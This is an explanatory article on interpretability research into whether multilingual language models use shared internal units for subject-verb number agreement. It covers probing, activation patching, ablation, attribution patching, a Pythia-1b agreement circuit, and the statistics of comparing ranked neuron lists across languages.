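# Do multilingual language models use the same units for subject–verb agreement in different languages? The causal evidence

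## What would it mean for languages to share an agreement mechanism?

In subject–verb agreement, a verb changes its form to match its subject. English speakers say "the doctor speaks" about one doctor and "the doctors speak" about several. Linguists call this number agreement when the verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Many languages have such a rule, and a multilingual language model (a neural network that learns to predict words in text from many languages) has to produce the right verb form in each of them without anyone programming the rules in. Researchers have therefore asked whether such a model uses the same internal parts for number agreement in every language or separate parts for each.

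In four European languages the pair looks like this, with the past tense added for comparison:

| Language | One doctor, present | Several doctors, present | One doctor, past | Several doctors, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor speaks | The doctors speak | spoke | spoke |
| French | Le médecin parle | Les médecins parlent | parlait | parlaient |
| German | Der Arzt spricht | Die Ärzte sprechen | sprach | sprachen |
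| Russian | Vrach govorit | Vrachi govoryat | govoril (man), govorila (woman) | govorili |

All four languages use different verb forms for third person singular and plural subjects in the present tense. (French speakers pronounce *parle* and *parlent* alike, but a model works from the spelling.) English distinguishes the fewest forms. In the present tense, a third person singular subject takes the ending *-s*, and all other subjects take the bare stem (Baerman and Brown, *Syncretism in Verbal Person/Number Marking*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures). In the past tense, only *be* changes with its subject ("was" and "were"). German distinguishes more forms, such as *mache* ("I make") and *macht* ("she makes"), though "we" and "they" both take *machen*.

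Russian verbs mark person and number in the present tense. In the past tense, they mark number, and in the singular also gender, but not person. *Gender*, from Universal Dependencies, a project that labels the grammar of sentences in many languages, lists 4,010 gender-marked verbs in one Russian collection, all of them singular and none marked for person.

Chinese verbs do not mark the subject's person or number, and neither do Swedish verbs in the present tense. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares Spanish, which has six different forms of "speak" for its six combinations of person and number, with Swedish, which uses *talar* for all six. A large minority of languages are like Chinese. Baerman and Brown found no marking of the subject's person or number on the verb in 57 of 198 languages. In *Verbal Person Marking*, Siewierska counted 82 of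 378 languages whose verbs do not mark person at all and 24 more whose verbs mark only the object's person. Together, these two groups make up nearly the same proportion.

Agreement is also less strict in some languages than in others. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built test sentences for 101 languages, 90 of them with number agreement between subject and verb, and first checked how strictly each language applies it. Plural subjects that came before their verb took a singular verb about 1% of the time in Dutch text and 84% of the time in Turkish, where speakers may leave the plural off the verb and usually do. A model that uses a singular verb with a plural subject in Turkish has therefore not made an error.

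These differences limit what two languages could share inside a model. The contrast that English, French, German and Russian all mark is third person singular versus third person plural in the present tense, and most of the experiments use it for that reason. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, restricted their matched sentence sets, known as CLAMS, to this contrast in those four languages and Hebrew. Even here the last step has to differ, since the model must raise the probability of "speak" in English and of *govoryat* in Russian. The languages could share the earlier steps of finding the subject, identifying whether it is singular or plural, and getting that information to the place where the verb goes.

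### The parts of a transformer

The models in the causal studies are all transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking others into fragments. Each token position gets a vector, a list of numbers. In multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early and much-studied model from Google, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in mBERT, and each layer adds its output to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

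Attention heads and MLPs (small feed-forward networks) do the adding. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is an MLP neuron.

Suppose a model has read "The doctor near the cars" and must predict the verb. The verb should agree with "doctor", which is singular, but the closer noun, "cars", is plural. Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor. To get the agreement right, the model has to move the information that the subject is singular from the position of "doctor" to the position where it predicts the verb. In a transformer, only attention can move information between positions. MLPs may then read, transform or amplify that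 information, as Gidi and colleagues note. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, including "observes" and "observe".

Most studies of agreement do not use "neuron" to mean an MLP neuron. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) count 9,984 neurons in mBERT, which is 13 times 768, or one for each coordinate of the input vectors and of the twelve layer outputs. These coordinates are part of the residual stream, which many heads and MLPs write to. Finding that one of them matters for agreement therefore shows where information about grammatical number is at that depth, but not which component put it there. Below, "unit" means any single component being tested, whether a coordinate, a head or something else.

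Models also differ in which text they can use. An encoder model, such as mBERT or the later XLM-R, learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. An autoregressive model, such as XGLM, Gemma or Llama, learns to predict the next token from only the text before it. This makes the agreement task different for the two types of model. For example, if "smile" is masked in "the farmers that the lawyer likes smile.", an encoder can still use the full stop after the gap. Mueller and colleagues point out that this may be enough to reveal that the missing verb belongs to the main clause and so agrees with "farmers". An autoregressive model has to predict the verb without the full stop.

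### Location, function and interchange

To say that French and English "share" a mechanism can mean at least three things.

The most modest claim is about location, namely that the units that matter for agreement in French also matter in English. Experimenters test this by ranking all the units by importance in each language and comparing the tops of the two lists. Most published numbers on sharing come from this kind of comparison.

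A claim about function is a claim that the units do the same job in both languages. Finding the same units in both does not guarantee this. An attention head might rank high in French because it carries the subject's number to the verb, and high in English because it picks up some other cue that happens to separate the test sentences. Gidi and colleagues therefore treat location and function as separate questions. After finding heads that rank near the top in two languages, they compare which words those heads attend to in each.

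Interchange is the claim that a signal from one language works in the other. One can test it by copying the activation that stands for "plural" in a French sentence into the network while it processes a singular English sentence, then checking whether the English verb turns plural. Interchange can fail even when the two languages share both location and function. For example, the same coordinate might carry the subject's number in both languages, but take the value +2 for plural in French and −2 for plural in English. The French plural signal would then push the English verb towards the singular.

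Interchange can also work when the two languages share few of their top-ranked neurons. If a model spreads "plural" over a few hundred neurons that each contribute little, ranking them individually will be close to arbitrary, and the top 30 for French and the top 30 for English may have little in common. Moving the whole pattern from one language to the other could still work well. A study that finds low overlap between single neurons therefore does not contradict one that finds interchange.

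Which claim is true also matters in practice. Gidi and colleagues observe that if languages rely on common circuitry, findings about a model's workings and corrections made to it may carry over from one language to another. But a correction carries over only if interchange holds. From the location alone, an engineer would learn little more than where to look in the second language.

### Why earlier methods could not decide the matter

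If a model reuses what it learned about agreement in one language when it processes another, then training on several languages together ought to help. In 2020, Mueller and colleagues tested this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained separate models on English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian, and one more on all five together. The combined model did worse in every language. Its average accuracy on the CLAMS sentences was 74% in English, compared with 77% for the English-only model, and 76% in Russian, compared with 85% for the Russian-only model. They saw no sign of transfer between languages and some sign of interference. However, they had chosen the training settings for a single-language model, and they cautioned that a larger combined network might have done better.

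Even without that caveat, the result would be hard to interpret, because accuracy measures how well a model handles agreement and gives very little evidence about which parts of the model do it. For example, two languages might interfere with each other because they compete for the same units.

Researchers used probing classifiers to study networks' internal activations. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is singular or plural, from those activations. If it succeeds on words it has not seen, the activations contain that information. According to Jumelet and colleagues, early studies of mBERT and small LSTMs gave mixed evidence on whether languages share representations of syntax.

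In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) conjectured that multilingual models encode a given grammatical category in the same subset of neurons whatever the language. They studied mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, covering 43 languages and 14 categories, including number, gender, case and tense. For each word in a collection of labelled sentences, they took the vector *h* from the model's last layer and the word's label π (for number, say, singular or plural). They trained a probe over many different sets *C* of coordinates to estimate p(π | *h*, *C*), the probability of the label given only the coordinates of *h* in *C*. A greedy search then selected the 50 most informative coordinates for each category in each language. They kept related word forms, such as "doctor" and "doctors", on the same side of the data split so that the probe could not succeed by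 memorising vocabulary.

On average, a pair of languages shared about ten of their top 50 coordinates. Grammatical number was among the most widely shared categories. Its overlap was statistically significant in 40% of 666 language pairs with mBERT, 51% with the smaller XLM-R and 74% with the larger. The figure was at most 23% for tense and 7% for mood. Languages tended to overlap more if they came from the same branch of a family or had more text in the training data.

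This was good evidence that information about number tends to be encoded in some of the same places across languages, but it does not establish any of the three claims about agreement, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Mueller, Xia and Linzen raised this objection in December of the same year. They also objected that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task on its own instead of revealing something the network already does. Stańczak and colleagues used a simple linear probe, which weakens the second objection but not the first.

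Suppose a model encodes "plural" in two neurons, A and B, but uses only B to choose the verb. A probe ranks neurons by how informative they are, so if A carries the cleaner signal in French and B does in English, the probe will rank a different neuron first in each language, even though the model relies on B in both. In a slightly different case, it would rank the same neuron first in both languages even though the model relies on different ones. Rankings by informativeness and by causal effect may well agree much of the time, but probing doesn't guarantee it, so it leaves open even which neurons the model uses for agreement.

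The probe provides even less evidence about function, because it doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses a coordinate. It doesn't establish interchange either, because Stańczak and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, and two probes can use the same coordinate with opposite signs, as in the +2 and −2 example. Training a probe on French and testing it on English would show whether the model encodes number in a similar format in both languages, but not whether it uses that format to select a verb.

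That study also did not test agreement directly. Its probe had to recover the grammatical number of a word in the input. A vector computed from "doctors" can encode "plural" from the word's ending alone, without the link to a verb elsewhere in the sentence that agreement requires.

To test whether a model uses a unit, an experimenter has to interfere with the unit and see whether the verb changes. The experimenter can swap in the unit's activation from another sentence (activation patching) or remove its contribution (ablation).

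## How does a causal test find the units that carry number?

One such test is causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how a treatment produces its effect. If a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator, and the analysis estimates how much of the benefit passes through it. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to number agreement, following earlier work by Vig and colleagues on gender bias. In their study, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the model's preference between two verb forms, and the mediator is a unit inside the network. This kind of analysis is easier with networks than with patients because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with a single unit changed.

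### From a swapped noun to an indirect effect

Take the prompt "The doctor near the cars", which needs the verb "observes" and not "observe". Finlayson and colleagues measure the model's preference with a ratio that has the wrong form on top:

*y* = p(observe | prompt) / p(observes | prompt)

If *y* is below 1, the model prefers the correct verb. The experimenter then changes the subject's number and nothing else, which gives "The doctors near the cars". Finlayson and colleagues call this the swap-number intervention. The ratio keeps "observe" on top, although that is now the correct form, so *y* should rise above 1. The total effect is the relative change in *y*:

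total effect = *y*(plural prompt) / *y*(singular prompt) − 1

To test one neuron, the experimenter runs the plural prompt and records that neuron's activation. They then run the singular prompt, overwrite the neuron with the recorded value, and let the later layers compute as usual. This is activation patching, and the relative change it causes is the neuron's natural indirect effect:

natural indirect effect = *y*(singular prompt, neuron patched) / *y*(singular prompt) − 1

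Mueller and colleagues explain that "natural" means the new value is one the neuron really has when the model processes some other sentence. Researchers average both effects over many prompts and verbs.

Here is the calculation for one prompt and one neuron, with invented numbers:

| Run | p(observe) | p(observes) | *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular prompt | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | |
| Singular prompt, one neuron patched | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.25 − 1 = 0.6 (indirect) |
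| Plural prompt | 0.09 | 0.015 | 6 | 6 / 0.25 − 1 = 23 (total) |

Patching this neuron raises *y* by 60%. The model still prefers "observes", but less strongly. A neuron with a positive effect supports the correct verb form, and one with a negative effect supports the wrong form. Researchers repeat the test for every neuron and sort the results into a ranked list, which studies of overlap compare between languages.

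The averaging can distort that list, because prompts with a very small starting *y* dominate an average of ratios. Suppose nine prompts each have a total effect of 23, like the one in the table. On a tenth, the model is almost certain, and *y* is 0.001 for the singular prompt and 6 for the plural, which gives a total effect of 5,999. The average over all ten is then about 621.

The same thing happens to indirect effects. A neuron that moves *y* from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10, even though the model still prefers the correct verb by about 90 to 1, while a neuron that moves *y* from 0.25 to 2 flips the verb but scores only 7. The scale is also lopsided, since an effect can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit. If a neuron multiplies *y* by ten on half of the prompts and divides it by ten on the other half, its average effect is about 4, so it looks important for agreement even though it does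 as much harm as good.

Finlayson and colleagues tested GPT-2, an English autoregressive model, and found total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size, when the verb directly followed its subject. If all prompts were alike, and singular and plural subjects equally easy, a total effect of 1,000 would mean that the model gave the correct form about 32 times the probability of the wrong one. But a minority of prompts on which the model was nearly certain could produce the same average, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it handles agreement in general.

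Newer work mostly avoids the problem by using the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

logit difference = logit(observes) − logit(observe) = −ln *y*

In the invented example, the logit difference is 1.39 for the singular prompt, 0.92 after patching and −1.79 for the plural prompt. The patch therefore produces 0.47 of the total change of 3.18, or about 15%. Doubling *y* changes the logit difference by the same amount whatever the starting value, and halving *y* reverses that change.

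Effects are also easier to add up when measured as logit differences. If two neurons act independently and each multiplies *y* by 1.6, patching both multiplies it by 2.56. Their indirect effects of 0.6 each sum to 1.2, which is less than the joint effect of 1.56, but their effects on the logit difference sum to the joint effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that most patching effects are roughly additive in this way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it can also detect components that work against the correct answer.

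### Patching and ablation answer different questions

An experimenter can also ablate a unit, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many sentences. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the unit's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether the model needs that output to vary between sentences. Patching in a plural value tests whether the unit can make a plural verb more likely.

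The unit may never take the value zero. If a neuron takes the value 4.8 for singular subjects and 5.2 for plural ones, later layers received only values near 5 from it during training, and a sudden zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to number. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes this point about most networks, except those trained with layers randomly switched off. Setting the neuron to its average of 5.0 would remove the information about number and barely disturb the rest of the model.

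Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also produce an unrealistic value. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured a neuron in Pythia-1b, an open research model, whose typical activation is −0.10 on singular nouns and 3.31 on plural nouns. Its average over equal numbers of each would be about 1.6, far from its typical value on either. Zero ablation changes almost nothing on singular nouns, where this neuron is already close to zero, so it can reveal what the neuron does only in sentences with plural nouns.

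The choice of intervention can change which units look important. When Finlayson and colleagues patched the attention heads of the 12-layer GPT-2 with values from the swapped prompt, positive and negative effects roughly balanced, and they suspected the effects were noise. When they set the heads to zero instead, one head in the lowest layer mattered for every type of sentence they tried. That head always attended to the second word of the prompt. This is weak evidence that the head carries number, since a head could be essential for processing the subject noun without distinguishing "doctor" from "doctors". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation, such as zeroing, in most situations.

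### Estimating patching effects from gradients

Patching is slow because each unit requires its own run of the model. Testing the 9,984 neurons of mBERT on 200 sentences takes about two million runs, for one sentence type in one language. Large models require far more runs. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

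Attribution patching is a shortcut. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the score (such as the logit difference) with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = (plural activation − singular activation) × slope at the singular activation

Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every unit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the singular prompt and 3 on the plural one, and the logit difference falls by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in the activation. The estimated effect is 2 × −0.2 = −0.4. This would be exact if the logit difference changed linearly with the activation. If the logit difference levels off before the activation reaches 3, the estimate is too large in magnitude. If it is flat near 1 and changes steeply later, the estimate is close to zero and the experimenter misses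 the neuron.

Kramár and colleagues found that attention often causes misses of this second kind, because a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word barely responds to a small change. They also found that the method can miss a unit when two large effects nearly cancel. For instance, a unit might raise the score by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the method overestimates the decrease by 10%, its estimate of the total effect is only 0.01. They advise using attribution patching to find candidates, then patching the top ones to check them.

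Attribution patching's estimates can have large errors. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the estimated and true effects of connections between components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task, none of them involving agreement. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by patching and 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to non-linear processing in the layers after the patched component, which explains why corrections that consider only the component itself do little.

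A later method, described by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, does cover agreement. They patched 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B and used the typical error in a sample of them to correct the estimates for the rest. On agreement and two other tasks, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. They also found that a component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a given task. This could distort comparisons between languages, because if the estimates rank the same units too high in French and in English, the two ranked lists will overlap more than the units that really matter do. They did not compare languages, so we don't know how often this happens.

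### Number units in English models

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) gave the first detailed causal account of agreement units in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used zero ablation, switching off the 1,300 units of an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia text one at a time. Two units stood out. With unit 776 off, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. With unit 988 off, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87% to 54%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Neither made much difference when the verb directly followed the subject.

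Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the two units worked. Each LSTM unit has a memory and gates that control what enters the memory and how long it stays there. Unit 988 stored a value when a singular subject appeared, mostly blocked input from the nouns that followed, and held the value until the verb. Unit 776 did the same for plural subjects. Another unit, 1150, stayed active from the subject to the verb, and its strong connections to the gates of both number units kept their stored values in place. Ten other units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Switching them off lowered accuracy on the easier sentences, where that noun is the subject.

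The swap-number intervention could miss units that the network relies on for correct agreement, such as unit 1150. This unit tracks the stretch between subject and verb, whatever the subject's number, so its activation should be nearly the same for "the boy" and "the boys". Patching it from one prompt to the other would then have little effect. A ranking by indirect effect therefore mostly finds units that carry number and tends to leave out units that identify the subject. Two languages could share units that identify the subject without this showing in the overlap between their top-ranked neurons.

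Finlayson and colleagues extended the search to English transformers, testing five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects kept growing towards the top of the network when the verb directly followed its subject. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects instead peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for subjects and verbs that are adjacent and one for those that are separated, similar to the division found in the LSTM.

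The position at which GPT-2 predicts the verb can explain at least part of the difference. When the verb comes directly after the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's own position, where the information about number already is. When other words intervene, attention has to move that information to a later position, and after the last attention layer, changing the vector at the subject's position can no longer affect the verb. The effect of patching neurons at the subject's position must then reach zero at the top of the network, even if the model identifies and encodes number in the same way in both cases.

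XLNet showed only one pattern, in which effects fell to zero at the top layer for all structures. Finlayson and colleagues conjectured that training on many word orders had kept it from developing separate mechanisms. But the neurons with the largest effects overlapped less between sentence structures in XLNet than in the other two models. Similar curves across layers can evidently come from different neurons. The same caution applies to curves from two languages, as in the multilingual experiments that Mueller and colleagues later ran with this method.

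Differences in model size also make neurons harder to compare. In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest individual effects were always weaker, and the peaks were spread over more layers. A list of the top 30 neurons may therefore capture a much smaller share of the mechanism in a large model than in a small one.

Another approach is to look for a circuit, a small set of components that can produce the behaviour on its own. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, searched for one among the 144 attention heads of the 12-layer GPT-2, replacing the activations of all heads outside the candidate circuit with activations from other, randomly chosen prompts. For singular names ("Alice"), a circuit of 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. However, every correct answer in this set is singular, so a circuit with a fixed bias towards singular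 verbs would also do well. For plural subjects ("Alice and Bob"), a circuit of 23 heads reached 53%, barely better than guessing, while the full model reached 88%. On the most varied set of prompts, it took 125 heads to reach 80%. Africa left out the MLPs and suggested that they might also contribute to verb conjugation.

### A circuit in Pythia-1b

In an October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues did include the MLPs. They studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. They gave it pairs of prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" and measured what they called the agreement gap, the average log ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The gap was 3.48, so the correct form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

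They scored each set of components in two ways:

necessity = (normal gap − gap after mean ablation) / normal gap

sufficiency = (normal gap − gap after patching) / (normal gap − gap with the subject swapped)

Necessity is 100% if ablating the components leaves the model with no preference between the verb forms. Sufficiency is 100% if patching them has the same effect as changing the subject.

A refined form of attribution patching supplied most of the candidate neurons. Yao and colleagues added a few by hand and removed three that turned out to be redundant. They were left with one attention head, in layer 13, and 18 MLP neurons, which handle number in three steps:

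1. At the subject's position, ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and stay close to zero for singular nouns and for other words.
2. The attention head copies the information to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. There, three neurons promote the correct verb form and five push against it. Replacing all five opposing neurons with their averages widened the agreement gap by about 25%.

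Ablating the whole circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity score of 78%. Patching it with activations from the opposite prompt moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency score of 83%. After the patch, the model typically gave the verb for the other number about 10 times the probability of the original verb, although the subject in the prompt had not changed. Testing the same head with all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only slightly, to 83%, and sufficiency to 88%.

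The head alone scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. It outputs 256 numbers, but a single direction in that 256-dimensional space accounted for essentially all of its effect on agreement. This account is much more compact than the one from earlier work on GPT-2. It also separates the steps that languages could share from the last step, which has to differ between languages.

The circuit also worked well on 80 Wikipedia sentences that were not used to find it, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But when Yao and colleagues put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. They suspect that the last eight neurons work only when the prediction comes right after a noun. The circuit is also incomplete, because a second head, in layer 15, and some neurons at the preposition carry information about number.

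Yao and colleagues then traced how the circuit developed over the model's 143,000 training steps. At step 512 the model still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 it got 99% of the pairs right. Accuracy changed little after that, ending at 95%, but the parts responsible kept changing. Reaching 50% on both necessity and sufficiency took about 555 neurons at the subject's position at step 2,000, about 42 at step 8,000, and about 31 at the end. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried grammatical number. By step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the same neurons now acted through it.

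The location also varied between training runs. Yao and colleagues examined ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, trained from different random starting points. The most important head changed during training in six of them, and by the end it was in one of several layers in the top third of the network. All ten had learned the same rule from English text, so the rule does not determine which head carries the number. Number agreement alone therefore does not explain why two languages in one network would rely on the same head.

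## How much overlap would chance produce?

Stańczak and colleagues found that two languages shared about ten of their top 50 coordinates on average. The overlap expected by chance depends on how many coordinates the layer has. Two random lists of 50 would share about three on average in a layer of 768, but ten in a layer of 250, in which case the observed overlap would be about what chance produces.

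To derive the expected number, suppose there are N units to choose from (the pool) and each language's list contains k of them. Fix the French list and draw the English list at random. Each English unit has a k/N chance of being on the French list, and there are k English units, so

expected overlap = k × k/N = k²/N

Mueller and colleagues compare lists of the top 30 neurons out of mBERT's 9,984. Two random lists of this kind share 900/9,984 = 0.09 neurons on average, which means that most pairs share none. The chance that they share at least one is

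1 − C(9,984 − 30, 30) / C(9,984, 30) ≈ 0.086

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. The fraction is the probability that all 30 English neurons come from the 9,954 that are missing from the French list.

de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, use longer lists and a smaller pool, the top 100 of the 768 neurons in one layer. Here chance alone gives 10,000/768 = 13.02 shared neurons. In one of their tests on mBERT, English and French shared 39, which is 3.0 times the expected number. This ratio of observed to expected overlap is the fold enrichment.

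For two lists of k neurons from a pool of N, the largest possible fold enrichment is N/k, reached when the lists are identical. This maximum is 7.7 for lists of 100 neurons from 768, and 333 for lists of 30 from 9,984. With the shorter lists, a single shared neuron gives a fold enrichment of 11. Comparing fold enrichments between studies that use lists and pools of different sizes therefore makes little sense.

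### Five languages at once

If five lists of k units are drawn at random from N, each unit has a (k/N)⁵ chance of being on all of them, so the expected five-way overlap is N × (k/N)⁵ = k⁵/N⁴. For lists of 100 from 768, this is about 0.029. In the same test on mBERT, de Varda and Marelli found three neurons on all five lists (English, French, German, Russian and Hebrew), about 104 times as many as chance would produce.

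The fold enrichment is large mainly because the overlap expected by chance is so small. A single shared neuron would have given a ratio of 35, and two would have given 70. If a little noise had moved one of the three shared neurons from 95th to 105th place in one language, the ratio would have fallen by a third.

A significance test helps here, because it gives the probability that chance would produce an overlap at least as large as the observed one. For two lists, the probability of sharing exactly x units is

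P(x) = C(k, x) × C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

and adding up P(x) for the observed overlap and everything above it gives the p-value. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections*, extended this to any number of lists and called the result the super exact test. For three lists, it goes through every possible overlap j between the first two, calculates the chance that the third list contains exactly x of those j units, and weights each result by the probability of j. Further lists work the same way. De Varda and Marelli used this test for all their overlaps.

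The first two rows below are hypothetical, and the last two are the mBERT results:

| Lists | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | Fold enrichment | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 30 from 9,984 | 0.09 | 1 | 11 | 8.6% |
| Two of 30 from 9,984 | 0.09 | 2 | 22 | 0.4% |
| Two of 100 from 768 | 13.02 | 39 | 3.0 | 6 in 10 trillion |
| Five of 100 from 768 | 0.029 | 3 | 104 | 3 in a million |

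The 39 neurons that English and French share are by far the strongest evidence against chance, although they have the lowest fold enrichment.

The five-way p-value assumes that all five lists are independent, but we already know that some pairs are similar. Five neurons were on the lists for English, French, German and Russian. A random Hebrew list would include 0.65 of those five on average, and the real one included three. The probability of getting three or more by chance is about 2%. This is some evidence that Hebrew shares neurons with the other four languages, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of three in a million would be. Five languages also have 26 possible combinations of two or more, and Wang and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

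### Which units belong in the pool?

The formulas so far assume that every unit is equally likely to make the list. This is a poor assumption for a whole network if the units that matter for agreement cluster in certain layers. If the top 30 neurons for French and the top 30 for English all come from the same 768-neuron layer but are otherwise unrelated, the two lists will share 900/768 = 1.17 neurons on average. A researcher who used all 9,984 neurons in the network as the pool would expect 0.09 shared neurons and report a fold enrichment of 13, which would be due entirely to both lists coming from the same layer.

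De Varda and Marelli avoided this by comparing neurons within a single layer, the one where a classifier was best at detecting agreement errors. If the lists span several layers, one can calculate the expected overlap for each layer and add up the results. For example, if each language has 15 of its top 30 neurons in layer 5 and 15 in layer 10, the expected overlap is 2 × (15 × 15)/768 = 0.59.

As a different check, Mueller and colleagues repeated their ranking on an mBERT with random weights and found almost no overlap between lists. The architecture or the test sentences alone are therefore unlikely to produce the overlap in the trained model. But the check doesn't correct for clustering, because training may cause agreement to concentrate in certain layers.

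Some neurons within a layer may also be more likely to appear on any list, for instance because their activations vary a lot whatever the task. Wang and colleagues simulated this problem with three lists of 200, 300 and 400 elements from a pool of 1,000. When 100 of the elements were twice as likely to be chosen as the rest, the test gave a "significant" overlap 17.8% of the time, though the rate should be at most 5%. With 100 such elements in a pool of 10,000, the rate was 2.7%.

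A layer of 768 neurons is closer in size to the smaller pool, so borderline p-values from a single layer are somewhat suspect. For English and French, a bias of this size would raise the expected overlap only from 13 neurons to about 14, well below the 39 they share.

### How similar are two lists from the same language?

Chance provides a floor for the overlap, but we also need a ceiling. The ranking is noisy, so even two samples of French sentences don't produce identical lists. The ceiling should therefore be below 100%, even for two languages with the same mechanism.

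Here is an invented example. French and English each rely on 100 of the 768 neurons in a layer. A researcher ranks the neurons using a limited sample of sentences, and each top-100 list contains 60 of the right neurons and 40 wrong ones. If the errors in the two lists are independent, the expected results are:

| Neurons the languages really share | Neurons their lists share |
|---|---|
| 13 (chance) | 13.0 |
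| 50 | 23.8 |
| 100 (all) | 38.4 |

In the last row, the mechanisms are identical, but the lists still share only 38 neurons. Of these, 36 belong to the mechanism (100 × 0.6 × 0.6) and about two are on both lists by chance. Two lists from separate samples of French would also share about 38, so this is the highest overlap we should expect between languages when the lists are this accurate. The overlap of 39 between English and French in mBERT could therefore reflect either partial sharing measured precisely or complete sharing measured badly.

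If we know the ceiling, we can correct for the noise:

corrected overlap = (observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

For the middle row this gives (23.8 − 13.0)/(38.4 − 13.0) = 0.43. The same formula also gives 0.43 for the real numbers, with a ceiling of 100. If one language's ranking is noisier than the other's, the denominator should be the geometric mean of (ceiling − chance) for the two languages.

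In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits overlap when the search is repeated on resampled data. They resampled each dataset 100 times, using GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks that included English agreement. They compared circuits by intersection over union, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, which for two lists of equal length would mean sharing 72% of their entries. When they drew new datasets from the same source, the average was 0.79. These figures are for connections between components, so they don't tell us the ceiling on overlap for neurons in mBERT, but they suggest that it could be well below 100%.

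Part of the noise comes from real differences between prompts. On a task other than agreement, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Gidi and colleagues used 50 prompts for each contrast. If effects on agreement varied as much as the exact effects in GPT-2, an average over 50 prompts would have a standard error of about 7% of the mean, which is enough to change the order of units with similar effects near the cutoff.

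The ceiling also has to come from the same kinds of sentences as the comparison between languages. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each of 1,000 English agreement prompts, built from templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] that the [nouns] [verb]". The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. A researcher who used one group of templates for French and the other for English could therefore mistake a difference between constructions for a difference between languages.

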